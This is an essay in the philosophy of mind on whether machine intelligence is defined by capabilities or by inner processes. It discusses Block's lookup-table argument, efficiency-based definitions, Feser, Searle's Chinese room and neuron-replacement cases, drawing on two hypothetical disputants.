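Block first repaired the view he meant to refute. If intelligence is whatever satisfies a human judge, it depends on how gullible the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. A sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" In *The mind as the software of the brain* (1995), Block reports that five of the ten judges at a 1991 contest in Boston, where he was a referee, took a version of ELIZA for a human.

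He therefore dropped the judge and made the large concession that someone could define a sensible reply without mentioning minds. He also replaced a system's dispositions with its capacities, since a paralysed person, or a clever person playing dumb, still has the capacity to reply sensibly. The resulting definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks.

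This definition withstands an objection that seriously weakened behaviourism about pain, namely that a good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it, because the faking itself seems to require intelligence.

Block's machine is meant to be such a pretender. Suppose a test lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists everything the judge could type first and writes one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, answer each the same way, and continue until the hour is full. To keep the replies consistent, they imitate one person, Block's Aunt Bertha. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply might be "Ask my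 nephew, he's the professor." During the test the machine only has to find each of the judge's remarks in its list and print the reply beneath it.

Unlike a recording, Block's machine has a sensible reply ready for any remark the judge might make, so it has the ability that the definition requires. Block nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of for exactly that point in the conversation. Block concluded that the capacity to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

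Block compared the machine with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, and he looks like a genius until someone discovers the method. Mara can easily answer this example. Jones would soon lose against a single grandmaster, so his results were poor evidence of what he could do. Block's machine is a better example because it has no such weakness within its hour.

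Block did not think a computer was unintelligent just because it owed its abilities to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents did much to produce it. He thought his machine was unintelligent because its processing was elementary, so an identical table that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent.

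Block also wanted to avoid saying that only human processing counts. He imagined Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His process view therefore rules out at least one way of producing behaviour without requiring any particular way. He said that the table lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, perhaps because it applies no general principles, and he wished he could say more about what this richness is. He pointed out that one doesn't need a theory of life to refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive. That is a fair defence of his counterexample, but it leaves Tom with little more than a placeholder for the essence of intelligence.

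According to *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. Typed conversation is a small part of what intelligent beings do, but Block had tried to cover the rest as well. He imagined a robot whose eyes, like a film camera, deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many series of them in a given time. In principle, programmers could list every series, along with those from the robot's other senses, and store a suitable movement for each.

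### The size of the table

Suppose the judge makes ten remarks and chooses each from a million possible sentences. The machine must store a reply to each of the 10⁶ possible first remarks. A million second remarks could follow each of those replies, so it needs 10¹² replies for the second remark, 10¹⁸ for the third, and so on. The tenth remark alone requires (10⁶)¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰ replies. If each reply could be stored in a single atom, these would use up the atoms of nearly a thousand Suns. A fourteenth remark would require 10⁸⁴ replies, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

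A million sentences is a very low figure. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has around 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree of replies is smaller because the machine needs only one answer to each remark. If the judge supplies fifty of the hundred sentences, the last layer has 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

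So nobody will ever build Block's lookup table. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott for the conclusion that it is at best logically possible, but grants that Block's objection still limits what behavioural tests can establish. A language model can't be such a table either, except perhaps for very short conversations, because the table wouldn't fit in a data centre. *Representation in large language models* (2025) finds it highly implausible, in the cases it discusses, that a model uses smaller tables for particular tasks.

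Block replied that a definition has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. The meaning of "bachelor" rules out married bachelors in any universe, even one with different laws of physics. If "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", no universe could contain an unintelligent machine that converses sensibly. But he described such a universe, in which matter is infinitely divisible and the whole table fits inside something the size of a human head.

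This answer works against Mara if she is offering a definition. She could instead present it as a scientific discovery that intelligence is an ability, like the discovery that water is H2O. But on Kripke's account water is H2O in every possible universe, so her claim would still have to fit Block's invented one. A case that could never arise is a weaker objection to someone like Coelho Mollo, who offers symptoms of intelligence without a strict definition.

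Mara could also accept that the table is intelligent. Harding and Sharadin make a similar allowance for Kevin, if he had memorised every Ming vase. People may be poor judges of a table with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, since they are used to much smaller ones. But accepting this would be uncomfortable for Mara, because she called her program intelligent for its ability to deal with unfamiliar questions, and the table already contains every question.

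Another response is to remove the time limit, since a finite table must eventually run out. Block pointed out that people would fail too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A defender can reply that people would keep going if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block agreed that this was probably true, but noted that the reply separates a person's way of thinking from their memory and motivation. A definition of intelligence based on what that way of thinking could do under such conditions already relies partly on what happens inside the person.

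### Limits on memory and time

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave Block a better reply at a conference in 1978. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block's table explodes in this way because each new remark multiplies its size by a million, whereas a person can talk for another minute without a bigger brain. Intelligence might then be the ability to respond sensibly without such an explosion.

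Researchers have proposed similar conditions for tests and definitions. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter mention the computer scientist David Dowe's suggestion that the Turing test should also require a compressed representation of the subject matter, which would exclude lookup tables. They did not add such a requirement to their own definition, and in *Universal Intelligence* they treated efficiency as an important goal for AI but not as part of intelligence.

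Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds efficiency into the definition itself. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that S can give to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of the program and data needed to specify S. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. With logarithms to base 2, its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. A table for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits, and its density falls to about 0.0001. The rules for long multiplication stay the same length however long the numbers are, so their density keeps growing. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain does. For a table that covers every 100-word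 conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, he obtains a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

The formula captures something most people would want to say about the table. On its own, though, a short program that copies out whatever anyone types would also score well, since it gives a different output for every input. The formula therefore relies heavily on Choi's further requirement that the outputs be correct for the domain, and correctness is easier to define in arithmetic than in conversation.

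Block had two objections to adding efficiency. One was that "averting" an explosion is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a smaller table with clever tricks might pass an ordinary test and count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not count, because our brains may only postpone it. However, a plain table cannot postpone it for long. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each could hold a whole reply, the brain could store the 10¹² replies needed for the judge's first two remarks in the example above, but not the 10¹⁸ needed for the third. Block's tricks would have to produce nearly all the replies, and tricks that could answer almost any remark from so little storage would begin to look like the general principles that he said the table lacked.

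His other objection was that new counterexamples would appear. He described a computer that works out the movement of every particle in your body and makes a robot type what you would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation causes no explosion. Block thought such a machine would only be mimicking someone doing philosophy, but he admitted he had no room for a full argument. This case is much less clear than the toaster. If Chalmers is right that a mind depends on the pattern of causes and effects, and the simulation reproduces that pattern, the machine may well be doing philosophy.

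Block thought the efficiency reply concedes the process view, because it makes intelligence depend on how a system produces its answers, and Choi openly accepts that two systems with identical outputs over a finite range can differ in what they know. But limits on time concede nothing. Running a marathon in three hours is a different ability from running it in six, and anyone with a watch can tell them apart. Limits on memory are harder for Mara to treat this way. In the actual world, she could measure the machine from outside and infer that it is too small to hold the table. In Block's universe of infinitely divisible matter, that inference would fail, so she would have to count what was stored inside. She would then have given up the view that intelligence is an ability regardless of inner makeup.

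Requiring compactness is a small concession, since it limits the resources a process may use without specifying the process. Many people would go further and say that compactness matters because of what it indicates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Its defenders say that to explain how a compact program could converse so well, one would have to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson found the idea extremely interesting, because it would give a distinction from computer science metaphysical significance, but he was reluctant to endorse it. If the concepts and reasoning make the program intelligent, and its small size is only evidence of them, then the reply is a version of Tom's view.

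### More with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also connect intelligence with economy, but they say more about the process. They note that some systems can be described much more simply than by listing their parts. An engineer, for example, can use properties such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without tracking any molecules. Such a description is called a coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as a system's internal use of coarse-grainings to solve many different kinds of problem. Their example is the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists use it, with small changes, for gravity, electric charge and sound.

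A calculator contains many efficient methods, but it cannot notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues therefore call it capable but not intelligent. They add that a gifted mathematician is not a vast collection of calculators, and is often rather bad at arithmetic. People admire the mathematician's ability to explain more and more with a few basic ideas. They conclude that intelligence is "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability".

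Much of this is compatible with the capabilities view. Learning quickly, adapting an old method and explaining a result in a few words are all things a system can do, and a tester could measure them by teaching it a new rule and counting the examples it needs. Meltem and Nevzat Subasioglu make a related point in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. Nobody thinks an adult unintelligent for failing questions on an unfamiliar subject, yet a test score mixes what a system has already encountered with its capacity to learn. This is a good reason to measure a different ability, but it does not show that intelligence is something other than an ability.

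An experiment that Krakauer and colleagues describe has the same ambiguity. Monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both species formed a similar pattern of activity across neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, and this pattern let them infer which set applied. When someone explained the task in words, people formed the pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding has causal power of its own. But if instruction and practice lead to the same pattern, the people differ from the monkeys in being able to learn from being told, which Mara would count as one more capability.

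Their view differs from hers because of the word "internal". They grant that every elegant method has a brute-force alternative that does the same job, but they would not call a system intelligent for using brute force, however good the results. Coarse-graining is also a more informative candidate for the essence of intelligence than Block's "richness", since it would explain why a system with limited means can succeed at so many tasks. That would not show that coarse-graining is intelligence, because one thing can explain another without being identical to it, as an engine explains a car's speed.

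### Gold and pyrite

Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, makes a more thoroughly essentialist case. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) responds to the *Nature* comment in which Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser sees three faults in this definition. It is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". It is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. It also lists things that follow from the essence of intelligence without stating the essence.

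Chen and colleagues could avoid the circle by listing the tasks, and they do mention mathematics, language and science. Feser's comparison with pyrite is weaker than it looks. Pyrite has fooled many prospectors, but it is brittle and has only about a quarter of gold's density, so simple tests can tell them apart. The example shows that a single observable property may be a bad definition, but not that a full account of what gold does would include pyrite. To show that, Feser needs a counterpart to Putnam's XYZ or Block's machine, something that passes every test for gold and still isn't gold.

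The third fault is the most important to him. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but he regards these features as consequences of its essence, which has to do with being H2O. Heavy water has the same two features, but he thinks its essence is different. Similarly, he thinks people can do mathematics and science because they are intelligent, and that immaturity or brain damage can prevent them from doing so without removing their intelligence. He takes the essence of intelligence to be a set of connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. Someone who has the concepts of metal and rust can form the thought that metal rusts, and then infer that a metal gate left in the rain will need paint.

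Feser's essence is therefore also made up of capacities. Mara could agree that reasoning is more basic than chemistry and ask why a program that reasons well lacks the capacity to reason. A commenter on Feser's post noticed another difficulty. Injury can stop a person from forming concepts and reasoning, just as it can stop them from doing mathematics. Feser can reply that the underlying power remains even when the person cannot exercise it. But then this power is the essence, and he has to say what it consists in and why a machine could not have it.

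### Is artificial intelligence a conjuring trick?

Feser answers by comparing AI to stage magic. Magicians such as Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and other ordinary methods to produce effects that look like magic. Even if magic were real, their tricks would not be magic, however baffling, because their methods are of the wrong kind. He argues that engineers likewise design AI to simulate intelligence by means that require no intelligence in the machine, so better methods only make the simulation more convincing.

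The analogy works for magic because everyone already agrees that magic would need more than ordinary means. Once we learn that a trick uses a hidden wire, we know it wasn't magic. Nobody has established that intelligence also depends on how the results are produced. A locksmith who copies a key may aim only at reproducing its shape, but the copy is a real key and opens the door. The capabilities view treats intelligence like the key. By comparing it to magic instead, Feser assumes that the right results are not enough, which is what he needs to show.

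Feser does give a further reason, in Searle's terms, which is that computers respond to the syntax of symbols and not to their semantics. The word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, so a program can produce suitable sentences by following the word, without grasping the concept. His argument is therefore not circular, but all its support now comes from the claim about syntax, and the comparison with conjuring adds none. The claim may also prove too much. A neuron responds to chemicals and electrical charges, not to what they mean, so a brain would seem to be using ordinary means as well. Feser can reply that the human intellect is not material, as he argues elsewhere, but someone who rejects that view has no reason to treat brains and computers differently. The reader who raised the point about injury also asked how human beings come to grasp meanings if they learn language only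 from other people's behaviour and other physical events.

Feser says that AI being a simulation is a conceptual point, not the best explanation of some evidence. But he also says that programs sometimes get nuances wrong, and that this reveals their lack of understanding. If mistakes are evidence against understanding, their absence must be some evidence for it. Suppose a system without understanding would make a mistake in 30 conversations out of 100, and one with understanding in 5. A conversation without a mistake is then about 1.4 times (95/70) as likely if the system understands. Feser could reply that no such evidence matters because we already know that the machine understands nothing, but then the mistakes don't matter either.

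The Subasioglus use "mimicry" more carefully. For them, a system mimics a capacity if it reproduces the outward signs without the mechanism that people ordinarily take the capacity to require. This definition at least gives an investigator something to look for inside the system. Block's table would also count as mimicry under this definition, provided that conversation ordinarily requires some processing richer than looking things up.

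### *Antiqua et Nova*

A year before Feser's essay, two Vatican departments drew a similar distinction in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. They object to using "intelligence" as if it meant the same thing for humans and AI. In AI, they write, people judge intelligence by whether a system produces appropriate responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated". They call this reductive and conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

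Part of the complaint is that the tests leave out emotions, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility, and a defender of the capabilities view could respond by adding more tests. The rest is about the nature of human intelligence, which the note treats as a faculty of the whole person. Following Aquinas, it distinguishes *intellectus*, an intuitive grasp of truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. Feser's account of concepts and inference covers much of this. The Vatican's view is not a pure process view, because it also includes the body, relationships with other people, and openness to what is true and good. It also does not reduce intelligence to biology, because it holds that the intellect belongs to a soul united with the body.

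The note warns that equating human intelligence too closely with AI could lead people to value one another for the work they can do. It insists that human dignity does not depend on abilities, and mentions unborn children and unconscious people. This is a reason not to base anyone's worth on intelligence, but not an objection to Mara's definition. If worth does not depend on ability, she can define intelligence as an ability without lowering anyone's worth.

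The Vatican also says that people should regard AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Block said much the same about Aunt Bertha's machine, whose every clever remark came from a programmer. But he did not extend this to all machines, because he thought engineers might one day give a machine its own means of learning and solving problems. In his view, a machine made in a factory could still have intelligence of its own, depending on what happens inside it.

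## How anyone could tell which inner nature matters

Essentialists have proposed several candidates for the essence of intelligence, including the causal powers of the brain, a rich enough kind of processing, and the grasp of abstract concepts. Defenders of the capabilities view object that nobody could discover which candidate is right. Searle thought that two systems could both pass the Turing test even if only one understood anything. If so, talking to them would never reveal which one understood. Researchers usually find out what something consists in by comparing things that have it with things that don't, but here they couldn't tell which systems belonged in which group.

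### Other minds

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered him in the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game. He wrote that, taken strictly, Jefferson's demand means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, and that the same would apply to other people. Turing pointed out that people don't usually argue about this and instead follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

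Turing doubted that Jefferson wanted to claim he could know nothing about other minds, and suggested that an oral examination of the machine might satisfy him. In his example, an examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers ask such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has only learned it by heart.

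Turing showed that Jefferson's standard of proof was too high, since nobody meets it even for their own family. But this does not show that people go by behaviour alone, since they may also rely on the fact that other people were born, grew up and have brains as they do.

Searle's critics used a similar argument against the Chinese room. They asked how he knew that other people understand Chinese, or anything else, except by their behaviour. A computer could in principle pass the same tests, they argued, so anyone who credits people with understanding on that basis should credit the computer too. In a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle said that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that it could not be just computation and its output, because those can exist without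 the mental state. He added that cognitive science takes it for granted that minds are real and knowable, as physics does with physical objects.

Searle is right that these are two questions. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash is attributing an infection to the patient, not a rash. But doctors can also test for the virus, so they can check how reliable the rash is as a sign. Searle does not say what the corresponding test for understanding would be. His answer also depends on the Chinese room, which he claims shows that the output can exist without the mental state. It offers no new argument to anyone who accepts the systems reply and thinks that the whole room might understand.

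Searle seems to have thought that consciousness is part of what we attribute to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that poses a difficulty for this view. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly say 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If understanding is the conscious experience, you misunderstood the question, although nothing you said would reveal it. It seems at least as natural to say that you understood the question and had a strange experience while doing so.

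### What people have in common

Tom can give a fuller answer than Searle did. He knows from his own case that something inside him produces his intelligent behaviour. Other people behave as he does and have brains like his, so he infers that the same thing produces their behaviour. He cannot infer this about the program, which behaves as he does but has no brain. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle defended this reasoning with the principle that similar causes have similar effects. He thought behaviour was good evidence of a mind only when combined with some knowledge of what causes it.

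In a 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, the neuropsychologist John Marshall treated visible similarities as weak evidence of a mind. Searle had said that people see minds in dogs partly because dogs have eyes, a nose and skin. Followers of Descartes in the seventeenth century saw the same features but concluded that animals were machines. Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, compared an animal's movements to those of clock wheels driven by a weight or a spring. Marshall thought it would take intricate reasoning and careful experiments, not a family resemblance, to show that even a chimpanzee has thoughts about anything.

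Another difficulty is that humans have too much in common. Everyone Tom has confidently called intelligent has warm blood, parents, a childhood, and billions of neurons connected in broadly the same pattern. Because these features always occur together, the human cases can't show which of them matters. Similarly, a farmer who puts both water and fertiliser on every field can't tell which one made the crops grow.

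The farmer could test the fertiliser by leaving it off one field. To run a similar test, Tom would need a being with some of the human features but not the others. Computers are like this, but he can't use them to settle the question because he and Mara disagree about whether they are intelligent. Philosophers have therefore imagined starting with a person, who everyone agrees is intelligent, and changing only the material the person is made of.

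### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a case in which surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with computer chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the original cell did. The remaining cells and the muscles of your tongue and lips receive the same signals as before. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Pylyshyn says that you would therefore go on talking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". What other people took for your words would be noises that the circuits caused you to make.

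Pylyshyn thought Searle's view that meaning depends on the material of the brain implied that you could lose meaning without any change in what you say. He did not believe this, and he expected readers to find it absurd. If it were true, he thought, meaning must be some odd substance that the brain secretes, and he wondered whether scientists were supposed to test for it by chemically analysing brain tissue.

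The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the case with the Chinese room. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons put a tiny artificial neuron beside each dead one and connect it by radio to a room where Searle sits with a program. When a light comes on, Searle works some switches, following the program, and the artificial neuron releases the chemicals the real one would have released. Otto's behaviour never changes, even when Searle is operating his entire brain. The question is whether Otto would notice anything, and if so, when and why.

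Searle was not committed to the outcome Pylyshyn described. Whitmer defends him with a similar case in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*. In it, someone spreads out a brain so that every neuron is separate but still connected, and replaces each neuron with a chip tuned to match it. Whitmer thinks Searle would accept that the person's mental states could survive, because the actual causal relations are still there. He quotes Searle's remark that it is "a testable empirical claim" whether silicon could do this job in a damaged brain.

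It is not obvious how to test which inner nature matters. A patient whose neurons had been replaced with chips would wake up and say that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true, because the chips send the same signals to the tongue. If the patient said that something was wrong, this would show only that a chip had failed to match its neuron.

Whitmer's own criterion is that the parts of a thinking system must interact electrically in a way analogous to the parts of a brain. This admits the chips and excludes anthills and heaps of beer cans. He then extends it to magnetic and optical interactions because that seems harmless, but does not explain why light should qualify if water pressure doesn't. The parts of an ordinary laptop also interact electrically, so whether it meets the criterion depends on which analogies with the brain count. Whitmer leaves that to experiment, but the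 experiment faces the same problem as before.

### Three ways the operation might end

Searle returned to the case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He imagined that you are going blind because your brain is deteriorating, and that doctors restore your sight by putting chips in your visual cortex. The deterioration continues, and they go on adding chips until no brain tissue is left. He thought that silicon was in fact most unlikely to be able to do everything neurons do, but he accepted that nobody could rule it out by argument alone. He described three outcomes:

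- Your mental life continues as before.
- Your experience gradually shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, you want to shout that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice say that you see something red.
- Your experience stays the same while you lose control of your body, until the doctors conclude that you are dead.

Searle took these possibilities to show that a mental state is distinct from the behaviour it normally causes. The third outcome is good evidence for this, and it resembles the real condition of people with locked-in syndrome. But it does not apply to Pylyshyn's chips, which keep the body moving as before.

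The essentialist needs the second outcome, but Searle's own theory makes it hard to believe. According to biological naturalism, processes in the brain cause every thought, including the horrified thought that you are going blind. But your remaining neurons are receiving exactly the signals they would have received if you could see, so they should be doing exactly what they would have done, and nothing in them could produce a new thought. If the thought comes from the chips, then chips can produce thoughts after all. David Chalmers similarly argued that such a system has no room for new beliefs to form. In a more consistent version of the second outcome, your experience would shrink while you went on believing that nothing had changed.

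### Fading qualia

Chalmers argued in 1995 that this version is implausible too. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a toothache feels. Suppose that you see vivid reds, and that a silicon duplicate of your brain, with every neuron replaced, would have no experience at all. Between the two is a series of cases, each with one more neuron replaced. Along that series, experience either disappears suddenly at some point or fades.

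If consciousness disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron out of roughly 86 billion makes the difference between vivid experience and none. Chalmers thought that nature was unlikely to contain such a jump. If consciousness fades, a person partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, has only weak experiences. Joe is at a basketball game and says that the players' shirts are bright red, but he experiences only a faint pink. He is awake, attentive and fully rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, and he concluded that the full silicon duplicate would be conscious as well.

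His argument assumes that a rational person whose mind is working normally could not be so badly wrong about their own experience. Brain damage can cause errors this large. In Anton's syndrome, for example, someone who has gone blind insists that they can see, but may walk into furniture. These patients' behavior reveals their blindness, however, and they usually have other difficulties with reasoning or memory, whereas Joe has none of these problems. An essentialist could still say that nobody has ever met a person whose brain was half silicon, so we have little idea what mistakes such a person could make. That is a fair reason for doubt, but not a reason to think that Joe's experience would fade.

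Chalmers was writing about experience and Pylyshyn about meaning, but the argument carries over fairly well. In the new version, Joe gradually stops understanding the word "red" instead of losing the experience. Understanding can be partial, as Searle's was in German, but anyone who talked to him in German could have found this out. Joe's understanding would have to fall from complete to zero without his ever misusing a word. The argument is somewhat weaker here, though, because it relied on Joe being a rational judge of his own mind. An essentialist who thinks that chips cannot support meaning will say that Joe is gradually ceasing to make judgements at all, so he is not mistaken about anything.

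Neither Pylyshyn nor Chalmers gives Mara the conclusion she wants. Their chips preserve both the brain's outward behaviour and the pattern in which its parts affect one another, so at most the cases show that the material doesn't matter if the pattern stays the same. A functionalist would accept that conclusion, as would many defenders of the process view.

Suppose the surgeons go further and replace neurons in groups. One chip replaces two neurons, then a thousand, and finally a single device replaces the whole brain and reproduces only its inputs and outputs. By then the device might contain only an enormous version of Ned Block's lookup table. Mara would have to say that no stage mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andy Clark thinks that the size of the units does matter, and that functionalists should describe the mind at a fine level, such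 as that of a neural network. Following William Lycan, he accepts that a system with large enough units could have the right functions and no experience. But he cannot find the right size by watching the patient, whose behaviour stays the same throughout. Functionalists who look beneath behaviour therefore have a smaller version of Tom's problem.

### Marshall's question

Searle had always accepted that a mind might have a different chemistry. Marshall thought this admission "gives the whole game away". He asked how Searle would know he had built a mind out of silicon unless he had an abstract description of what it shared with a human one. That description could not mention carbon or neurons, since the silicon mind would contain neither. Marshall concluded that the description would have to be nonmaterial, in which case Searle's opponents had been right to look for one.

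Searle needs a description that covers both cases, but it can describe a physical effect rather than a program. "Pumps blood", for example, covers both a muscular heart and a plastic one. Searle could look for a similar effect in the brain, perhaps a kind of electrical field or chemical feedback that silicon could also produce.

He offered only the power to cause mental states, which doesn't help anyone tell whether the silicon machine has any. A doctor, by contrast, can measure the blood flow a device produces without first deciding whether the device counts as a heart. Marshall's question therefore remains strong, even though he was wrong to assume that any answer would have to favour strong AI.

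### What natural selection can favour

Another objection comes from evolution. According to Searle, something built out of water pipes could in principle deal with the world as well as a person does, yet understand nothing. But an animal survives and reproduces because of what it does, and its predators, mates and rivals can respond only to its behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, if creatures with and without understanding would behave alike in every situation, natural selection could not have favoured those with it. It would then be puzzling that anyone understands anything.

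Daniel Dennett used evolution to attack a different part of Searle's view, the claim that people have a kind of intentionality that machines can only borrow from them. In 1987 he asked readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule, which will need energy and protection for hundreds of years. You can't foresee every danger, so you build a robot to carry the capsule, find power and change its plans as necessary. You might say that the robot's goals are really yours, and that its inner states mean something only because of what you built it to do. Dennett replied that natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines that help their genes survive. He concluded that if the robot's intentionality is borrowed, so is ours, and people have no original kind that the robot lacks.

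An essentialist can answer that the robot's owner had purposes to give it, whereas natural selection has none, so human beings, if they have purposes at all, cannot have got them from natural selection. This answer does not undermine Dennett's comparison as an account of how purposes could arise. A robot that has had to look after itself for four centuries might also end up with goals that nobody gave it.

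The first objection, that selection could not have favoured understanding, is mistaken because selection can favour something for its effects even if something else could have had the same effects. Human blood carries oxygen with haemoglobin, which contains iron, while the blood of octopuses and horseshoe crabs uses haemocyanin, which contains copper. For selection to favour haemoglobin, it only had to work better than the alternatives that actually turned up in our ancestors. Similarly, understanding may be how human brains came to produce intelligent behaviour, even if a very different mechanism could have produced the same behaviour.

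This reply works only if understanding has effects of its own, so an essentialist who uses it can no longer treat understanding as something that merely accompanies the brain's activity. That makes the capabilities side's main objection easier to answer. Physiologists know what haemoglobin contributes because they can observe what fails when carbon monoxide stops it from carrying oxygen. If understanding has comparable effects in people, neuroscientists should be able to identify them and find out what happens when something interferes with them.

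The reply also implies something essentialists may not like. If two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and only one involves understanding, evolution on another planet might have produced the other, so that planet could have poets, engineers and philosophers who understand nothing.

### The visitor

Suppose a visitor from such a planet lands on Earth. It learns Chinese in a few months, repairs its ship with unfamiliar tools, and gradually gets better at making jokes. It has nothing a biologist would recognise as a cell, and nobody knows its chemistry. Almost everyone would call it intelligent straight away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it might be risky to offend such visitors by withholding judgement until after a brain scan.

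Critics accuse Searle of chauvinism about substances, meaning that he favours the material humans are made of. This is unfair to his stated view, which allowed for both Martian and silicon minds.

The charge is more serious when it concerns evidence. Tom refused to infer intelligence in the program because it has no brain like his. But he knows nothing about what is inside the visitor, so his argument from shared makeup gives him no more reason to call the visitor intelligent than the program. If he calls the visitor intelligent at once and still doubts the program, he must be relying on something other than shared makeup.

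He may reply that the program's makers trained it on human writing, which suggests another explanation for its humanlike answers, whereas nobody arranged for the visitor to sound like anyone. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on whether something is made of carbon or silicon. It would apply equally to a visitor that had spent ten years studying our broadcasts to impersonate us. Mara could also accept it as a reason to test the program on questions that imitation would not help it answer.

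The visitor might have doubts about us too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens discover that our heads contain meat and refuse to believe that we can think. Their reasoning is the same as Tom's. Every thinker they have met is made of something else, and their explanation of how thinking works doesn't involve meat. We know they are wrong because we are made of meat and can think. An argument from shared makeup always favours whoever makes it, so it can justify confidence about one's own kind but is a poor basis for denying minds to others.

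An essentialist doesn't have to rely on that argument. Tom could provisionally treat the visitor as intelligent and change his mind if a scan revealed a giant lookup table. A jeweller also changes his mind when a ring he took for gold turns out to be pyrite, and that isn't chauvinism. But jewellers know why density and brittleness matter. Tom has to explain why finding a lookup table would be a reason to withdraw his judgement, while finding copper in the visitor's nerves would not.

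### What a test would need

Inspection can reveal facts that behaviour does not, so the capabilities side goes too far if it claims that such facts are unknowable. A chemist could quickly tell Putnam's XYZ from water, and Tom can look inside the program. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt even argued that it is easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, since we can see exactly how the machine works. But inspection would show many differences between the program and a brain, and Tom would still have to know which ones mattered.

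Introspection can give Tom a sample of intelligence, like the water in the glass, but he can't use it to find out which inner nature matters. In his 1992 book, Searle argued that the subjective features of pain could not be objective features of the brain. Paul Churchland replied in the London Review of Books in 1994 that this doesn't follow from the fact that people know their pains by introspection and don't know their neurons that way. Someone may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, but they are the same substance. Searle insisted that he was talking about what exists, not about how people know it, and Churchland answered that he was then assuming what he had to prove.

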